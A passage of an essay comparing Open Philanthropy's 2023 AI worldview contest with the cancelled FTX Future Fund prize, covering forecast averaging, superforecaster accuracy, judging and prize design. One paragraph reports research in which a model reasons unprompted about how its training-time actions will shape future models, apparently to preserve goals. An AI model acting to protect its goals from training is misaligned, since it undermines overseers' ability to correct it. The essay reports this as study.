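Bates's 1.6% depends on two choices, which are easier to see in a small example. Suppose catastrophe requires three stages, and one forecaster thinks each is 90% likely while another thinks each is 10% likely. Their overall probabilities are 72.9% (0.9³) and 0.1% (0.1³).

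The ordinary (arithmetic) mean of those is 36.5%. Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which means converting each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the odds together and, for two forecasters, taking the square root:

√(2.69 × 0.001) ≈ 0.052

Converted back, that is a probability of 4.9%. The same two opinions give an answer seven times lower.

Zach Stein-Perlman thought the geometric mean was the wrong average and that the headline figure should have been the arithmetic mean, 9.7%, about six times Bates's figure. Sanders added that a single answer of 0% would have made the whole estimate zero. Jaime Sevilla, of the research group Epoch AI, defended the geometric mean, saying it has the best record for combining forecasts of complex events. Sevilla said the arithmetic mean has the opposite fault, because one alarmed expert in ten can set a minimum for the result, and that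 anyone who answers 0% is probably not taking the question seriously.

Both sides have a point, because they interpret the numbers differently. If the numbers are several experts' opinions, how to combine them is a practical question and Sevilla's track record is relevant. If they are one person's uncertainty about which world we live in, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. Bates's talk of low-risk and high-risk worlds suggests the second reading.

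Sevilla thought the core problem was that Bates treated the answers at each stage as independent, as if someone pessimistic about one stage were no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. In the example, this means drawing each stage's probability at random from either forecaster, which gives eight equally likely combinations.

| | Each forecaster's own answers kept together | Stages mixed as if independent |
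|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Mixing lowers the estimate whichever average one uses. The choice of average changes the estimate more here, but Sevilla's point is that mixing is the mistaken step. Mixing also makes high-risk worlds rarer. Half of the real forecasters put the risk at 72.9%, but only one in eight mixed combinations gives that figure. Sevilla would have calculated each person's total probability before combining the totals.

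This criticism weakens what might have been the most valuable part of the essay. Open Philanthropy had asked for essays that changed the shape of a judge's probability distribution, and Bates was right that a single average can hide a split between safe and dangerous worlds. But the claim that the true risk is probably under 3% comes from combining different respondents' answers, when each respondent's answers belong together. Sevilla also doubted that a survey of this kind was strong evidence, however one averaged the answers.

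### Wheaton's 1% and the superforecasters

Wheaton's estimate that deceptive alignment has less than a 1% chance of arising by default drew fewer complaints, and later evidence bears on it more directly. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, 2026) reported that the model occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

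That partly fits Wheaton's account, in which a model learns what its trainers want before it develops long-term goals of its own. But Wheaton also expected concern for anything beyond the current training episode to come late, and an existing model already shows some. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This makes "less than 1%" look overconfident, though it isn't a case of deceptive alignment, and one model's occasional reasoning can't refute a probability. The essay is still useful because it named in advance the conditions to watch for.

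The XPT's forecasts have held up worse, at least on the speed of AI progress. Its superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million. They gave AI roughly a 5% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Later forecasts by superforecasters were also too low. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI predictions and found that those of superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

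The tournament's low estimates of extinction risk could still be correct, since someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and be right that people will cope with it. But the main reason to defer to superforecasters on extinction was their record on questions that resolve sooner, and that record is now poor on AI. The Open Philanthropy staff who kept expecting fast progress despite the tournament were right to do so.

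## Was this a good way to test a funder's views, compared with the cancelled FTX prize?

Open Philanthropy's contest treated entrants better than the Future Fund's prize would have, because judges looked at every essay and six writers were certain to be paid. But it was a weaker test of the funder's views. The Future Fund would have paid its largest prizes only if its probabilities moved by a stated amount, so the public would have known when an essay had changed its views. Open Philanthropy awarded all its prize money without saying what any of the essays had changed.

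### What the Future Fund offered

Beckstead and colleagues thought that their interest in AI rested on difficult judgment calls that outsiders had not examined closely enough. They strongly suspected that at least one of three things was true: AI was a "misguided sideshow", it deserved even more of their attention, or they were working on the wrong parts of the problem. The answer would affect how they spent hundreds of millions of dollars. They also wanted to find out whether big prizes are a good way for a philanthropist to buy knowledge.

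They published three credences and put a price on moving each one:

| Claim | Credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

These thresholds favored reassuring essays, while Open Philanthropy's scoring did not. Moving the first credence from 15% to below 3% takes evidence that divides the odds by about 6, while moving it above 75% takes evidence that multiplies them by 17. For AGI by 2043, the factors are about 8 and 12. The $500,000 thresholds also favored reassuring essays, and nobody could win a threshold prize by showing that AGI was almost certain by 2100. If the prize had gone ahead, its biggest winners might well have leaned towards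 low risk and long timelines too.

The Future Fund also offered $200,000 for an analysis that became the standard reference on one of the questions, and the same for a standard critique of its position. If nobody won a larger prize, it would still pay $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to each of at least three more. These minimum prizes totalled $195,000, slightly less than the $225,000 that Open Philanthropy later paid. The second contest was therefore about as generous as the first to entrants who had no hope of changing views enough to win a larger prize.

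Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, was to choose a jury of superforecasters. The jurors would review some of the most upvoted or nominated entries and look for any that they would have rewarded but the Future Fund had not. They could add a prize of $200,000 or more on each of the three questions, as well as smaller prizes. Beckstead and colleagues explained that entrants could reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit it if that turned out to be a mistake.

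The prize lasted about seven weeks. After FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff resigned, Beckstead added a personal note to the announcement saying payment now seemed very unlikely. Entrants were already asking whether anyone would still judge their work. In the thread *Question just to double-check*, one commenter had asked Holden Karnofsky whether Open Philanthropy would take over. Another wondered why this prize mattered more than the fund's other broken commitments, since many of those were to projects the commenter considered at least as good. On November 21, Schukraft promised a new contest with less money, different judges and different criteria.

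| | Future Fund (2022) | Open Philanthropy (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize | Six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 |
| Trigger for payment | Crossing a threshold, with smaller prizes for the most informative entries | The six highest scores for changing or clarifying judges' views |
| Judges | Future Fund staff, plus a superforecaster jury that could add winners | Anonymous Open Philanthropy staff and contractors |
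| Time allowed | Three months | 82 days from launch, or over eight months for people who started with the first prize |
| Outcome | Collapsed before the deadline | 135 entries, six winners |

### Which complaints did the second contest answer?

Beckstead had asked readers to imagine that the prize had failed to change anyone's mind, and to say why. They had plenty of suggestions.

The published credences were Beckstead's own and did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team. Guy Raveh, commenting on Beckstead and colleagues' post, thought it "weird and unproductive" to spend so much on persuading one person when an essay ought to persuade many. Open Philanthropy's panel had a wide range of credences, which largely resolved this problem.

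The contest did not address the most upvoted complaint, that nobody knew what would persuade the judges. Habryka had begun an essay arguing that the risk was high, but he assumed that Beckstead had read most of the same arguments and must disagree because of some other belief, which Habryka could not guess. Beckstead replied that he found Joe Carlsmith's analysis broadly right, and that he would probably change his mind if someone showed that its individual premises deserved much higher or lower probabilities.

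Another commenter, nostalgebraist, had the same problem from the skeptical side. Open Philanthropy had already paid experts to review the reports that Beckstead relied on, and some of the reviews were scathing. The economist Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth at "Like 0% low". Nostalgebraist asked why an outside expert would expect an essay to change anything if those reviews hadn't. Tom Davidson, who wrote the reports, replied that he had published a response to every review. He also thought nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound harsher than they were, since some critics objected to the precision of his numbers rather than their size.

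Yonatan Cale worried that if entrants attacked arguments the Future Fund didn't hold, the fund might pay nobody and conclude that they had found no flaws in its views, despite a $1.5 million bounty. Open Philanthropy avoided that by guaranteeing six prizes, but it told entrants even less about which arguments to attack. Beckstead had at least explained his reasoning under his own name, while Open Philanthropy's judges were anonymous.

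Linch thought the Future Fund's three months was too short. It suited people who already had an argument in mind or written down, and Linch suggested six months or a year for anyone who had to work one out. Open Philanthropy's contest gave more time only to people who had been following the forums since 2022. An expert who first heard of it at the launch in March had 82 days, nine fewer than the Future Fund had allowed.

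Beckstead and colleagues had also said that they would not read everything, and would rely partly on people they trusted to tell them what deserved attention. A commenter called Finngoeslong wanted a promise that somebody would look at each entry, "even if it's an intern skimming it for 10 minutes". Finngoeslong pointed out that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy contest had received almost no votes or comments on the forum, so a judge who relied on popularity would have missed them. The 2023 contest's clearest improvement on the FTX prize was that Open Philanthropy screened every entry and accepted unpublished essays.

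The FTX prize's thresholds also drew criticism. An essay that moved Beckstead from 15% to 8% might have earned nothing, because prizes for intermediate shifts were at the fund's discretion. NunoSempere wanted a fixed payment for each unit of movement. Otherwise, two essays might together move an estimate past a threshold but only the second would be paid, and a writer with evidence on both sides would do best to leave out one side's evidence.

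Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that small shifts in a funder's views are worth much less than they seem. In his example, a funder thinks early and late AGI equally likely and splits its money evenly between preparing for each. If its estimate for early AGI rises to 51%, it should move 1% of its money, and each dollar it moves will do only about 1% more good. If the estimate rises to 60%, it should move ten times as much money, and each of those dollars will gain about ten times as much, so the larger shift is worth about a hundred times as much. Lukas Finnveden noted that the example assumes a particular rate of diminishing returns. NunoSempere accepted that big shifts might be much more valuable, but thought a funder should still reward people for information and not only for changing its mind.

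Open Philanthropy sided with NunoSempere in practice, since its scoring could reward a change of any size in the judges' views and gave a third of the marks for clarity. But according to Schukraft, the winners had not changed the judges' views much, so by Cotton-Barratt's arithmetic the contest may have given Open Philanthropy very little guidance on how to spend its money.

Neither contest let entrants challenge the funder's choice of questions. Michael Dickens pointed out that the Future Fund had said it might be focusing on the wrong aspects of AI, yet its prizes did not seem to reward anyone who showed that it was. He also thought it would be far easier to shift the fund's estimate of the cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten than to move its estimate of the risk from 15% to 1.5%, although either would have the same effect on the value of AI work. Beckstead replied that the fund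 had wanted to start with something it could judge cleanly. The commenter philgoetz complained that the fund "just wants help tweaking its Gantt chart".

Open Philanthropy kept two of the three questions. It left out the danger of people misusing AI to gain power, although Steven Cuppen had asked for a broader contest that would include it in a comment on Schukraft's November post. Beckstead and colleagues had also offered no threshold prize for this danger, even though they had named it as one of the two great dangers of AI.

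### Who should judge?

When Open Philanthropy offered to replace the cancelled FTX prize, a commenter called c.trout congratulated it on using judges from outside effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had promised only "a different panel of judges", and the judges all turned out to be its own employees and contractors.

Two days after the launch, the philosopher David Thorstad objected in a comment on Schukraft and Favaloro's post. He wrote that effective altruists had strong and unusual views about AI, and that the result would be more credible if the judges represented the field as a whole. Larks replied that the aim was to inform Open Philanthropy's work, not to "farm prestige", and that Open Philanthropy was by far the best judge of what informed it.

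More broadly, Thorstad argued that social scientists increasingly agree that like-minded groups drift into groupthink and extremism, especially when people choose to join them and do much of their talking online. He thought a contest judged by such a group would probably reinforce what the group already thinks. Larks thought this was a reason to hire people with different views and invite entries from them, but not to change the judges. In Larks's view, if the panel included a social conservative, for example, someone might win by appealing to her with arguments that Open Philanthropy found unconvincing, and Open Philanthropy would learn nothing.

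Schukraft shared the concern about groupthink and said that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges but decided against them because an outsider would find it harder to represent its point of view. Schukraft admitted that the staff might not recognize an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style, and mentioned a separate project in which staff members were debating AI risk directly with people who disagreed with them.

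When David Mathers asked Thorstad what he would do instead, Thorstad described a conventional scientific prize. A foundation would put at most one or two of its own people on the panel and fill the rest with established scientists, academics and people from industry. It would advertise widely, allow at least six months, welcome papers of normal length and hide the authors' names from reviewers. Mathers conceded the point. Nathan Young disagreed, and wrote in May that external judges seemed "kind of meaningless" when Open Philanthropy wanted changes to its own plans. Chris Leong thought both kinds of contest were reasonable and suggested running the other kind afterwards.

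Larks and Young are right that only Open Philanthropy could say which essays had changed its staff's minds. But Thorstad worried about essays that should have changed their minds and didn't, which the staff are badly placed to find. The Future Fund's jury would have partly met both concerns. It could add winners but not remove any, so Larks's social conservative could not have taken a prize from an essay that the staff found useful. Any essay that the jury rewarded after the staff had passed it over would have pointed to a possible blind spot.

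It is less clear that outsiders would have satisfied the people who later complained about the winners. In September 2022, Thorstad had asked the Future Fund for judges who were less worried about AI than typical effective altruists. A panel like that would probably have chosen even more reassuring essays, and so might a jury of superforecasters, given how far superforecasters underestimated AI progress. (The public might have been a different matter. Mathers cited a Monmouth University poll in which 55% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten the human race.)

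Other readers suspected the insiders of the opposite fault. Greg Colbourn suggested in 2022 that a gloomy outlook "just doesn't fit in" at a large, prestigious philanthropy. Geoffrey Miller agreed that psychological and cultural biases might keep essays arguing for higher risk from winning, even if their logic was compelling. Miller was writing about the Future Fund's prize and said only that this might happen. Still, he publicly warned of the kind of slant that Yudkowsky later called predictable, a year before Open Philanthropy announced its results.

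Open Philanthropy paid for an outside check separately from the contest. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, slightly more than the contest's six prizes combined, for superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and make their own forecasts of AGI and catastrophe. The results appeared less than three weeks after the contest winners were announced, in Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The review tested some of the same beliefs, but it could not show whether the contest judges had missed a good essay.

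### Did the prizes produce new work?

Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that contests like these were worthwhile. Commenting on Schukraft's November 2022 post, Stein-Perlman questioned whether they produce much good work that the same people wouldn't have done anyway, and whether they direct effort or money to the right places.

A writer called porby offered a counterexample. Porby already had a grant to work on AI safety part time, and did all of that work as usual during the week of writing an entry for the Future Fund. The entry took time away from unrelated business instead. Porby would almost certainly not have written the essay without the prize or some other payment.

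That essay, *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, has 344 points on LessWrong's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which supports the other side, has 385. So the cancelled prize at least attracted popular essays on both sides. But authors could attach the prize's tag to anything new they published, and Linch had warned that the prize would mostly suit people who already had an argument ready. The page therefore doesn't show how many of these essays people wrote because of the money.

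At least three of Open Philanthropy's six winners had some connection with the earlier prize. Bates's essay began as an entry for it. On the day the Future Fund announced the prize, a commenter called zdgroff, evidently Freitas-Groff, asked for help collecting reference classes for AGI takeover. In November, Basil Halperin and others asked whether recent work would be eligible for the replacement contest. Freitas-Groff and Halperin might have written their essays anyway, but Open Philanthropy's offer seems to have saved some of the work done for the first contest.

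The contest was also cheap. Open Philanthropy paid an average of about $1,670 per essay received. If a typical entry took a week, as porby's seems to have done, the entrants together put in more than two and a half years of work. Dan Oblinger thought prizes were an efficient way to reach capable people without full-time funding for AI safety, and guessed that there were ten of them for every researcher who had it.

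The competition also had drawbacks. When another prize came along, porby noticed an incentive to keep information secret so that the entry would look more original, but published it anyway. Miller thought entrants might withhold helpful comments from rivals. The commenter Emrik worried that people who could have been trying to solve the alignment problem would write forecasts about it instead.

### The missing reasons

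Five of the six prizes went to essays on risk. In a comment on Schukraft's announcement of the winners, Ted Sanders, who had written about timelines, accepted that the rules had never promised an even split. But he said that if the judges cared more about risk, he would have liked to know before choosing his question. Habryka had made the same complaint about the Future Fund, but Sanders made it as an entrant.

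Other readers wanted to know what the judges had learned. ShayBenMoshe reminded Schukraft of the three ways an essay was supposed to inform the panel, and asked whether any submission had done so and how. ShayBenMoshe added that it would also be worth knowing if none had because the contest was less useful than Open Philanthropy had hoped. Max H asked whether the judges had found any of the published rebuttals convincing. Miller asked for reactions to his own losing entry, in private if necessary. Schukraft replied in the thread but didn't address any of these requests.

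Zvi Mowshowitz argued that readers could not tell which of the winners' points the judges had found useful and which they had dismissed, so they did not know what to build on. Mowshowitz wrote that entrants and judges had both worked hard, and "almost no one will know what to do with all of that".

The Future Fund had not planned to explain its decisions either, but a $500,000 prize for an essay on catastrophe would have shown that its estimate had moved from 15% to 7% or less, or to 35% or more. Open Philanthropy was going to pay six people regardless, so readers could learn from a prize only that an essay had beaten the others. The judges' reasons are therefore more important in the second contest than in the first. The argument for using staff as judges also makes those reasons more important, because if only Open Philanthropy could say what had informed it, nobody else could supply them.

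Michael Cohen, later one of the winners, had suggested a remedy in November 2022. Anonymous reviewers would send comments to the entrants, who would reply, and the reviewers would then revise their assessments before anyone chose the winners. Academic conferences often work this way. It would have been a lot of work for 135 entries, but Open Philanthropy could have limited it to the finalists. Entrants could have answered the judges' doubts before the decision, and the judges would have had written reasons ready to publish.

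Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an account of what it learned from the contest. Schukraft's later comments on the EA Forum don't include one, although Schukraft did mention, in a discussion of hiring, that a team at Open Philanthropy might periodically survey senior staff on questions such as AI timelines. A survey of the judges would have largely answered ShayBenMoshe. Open Philanthropy had published the judges' range of credences in March and could have asked them for the same two numbers again in September.
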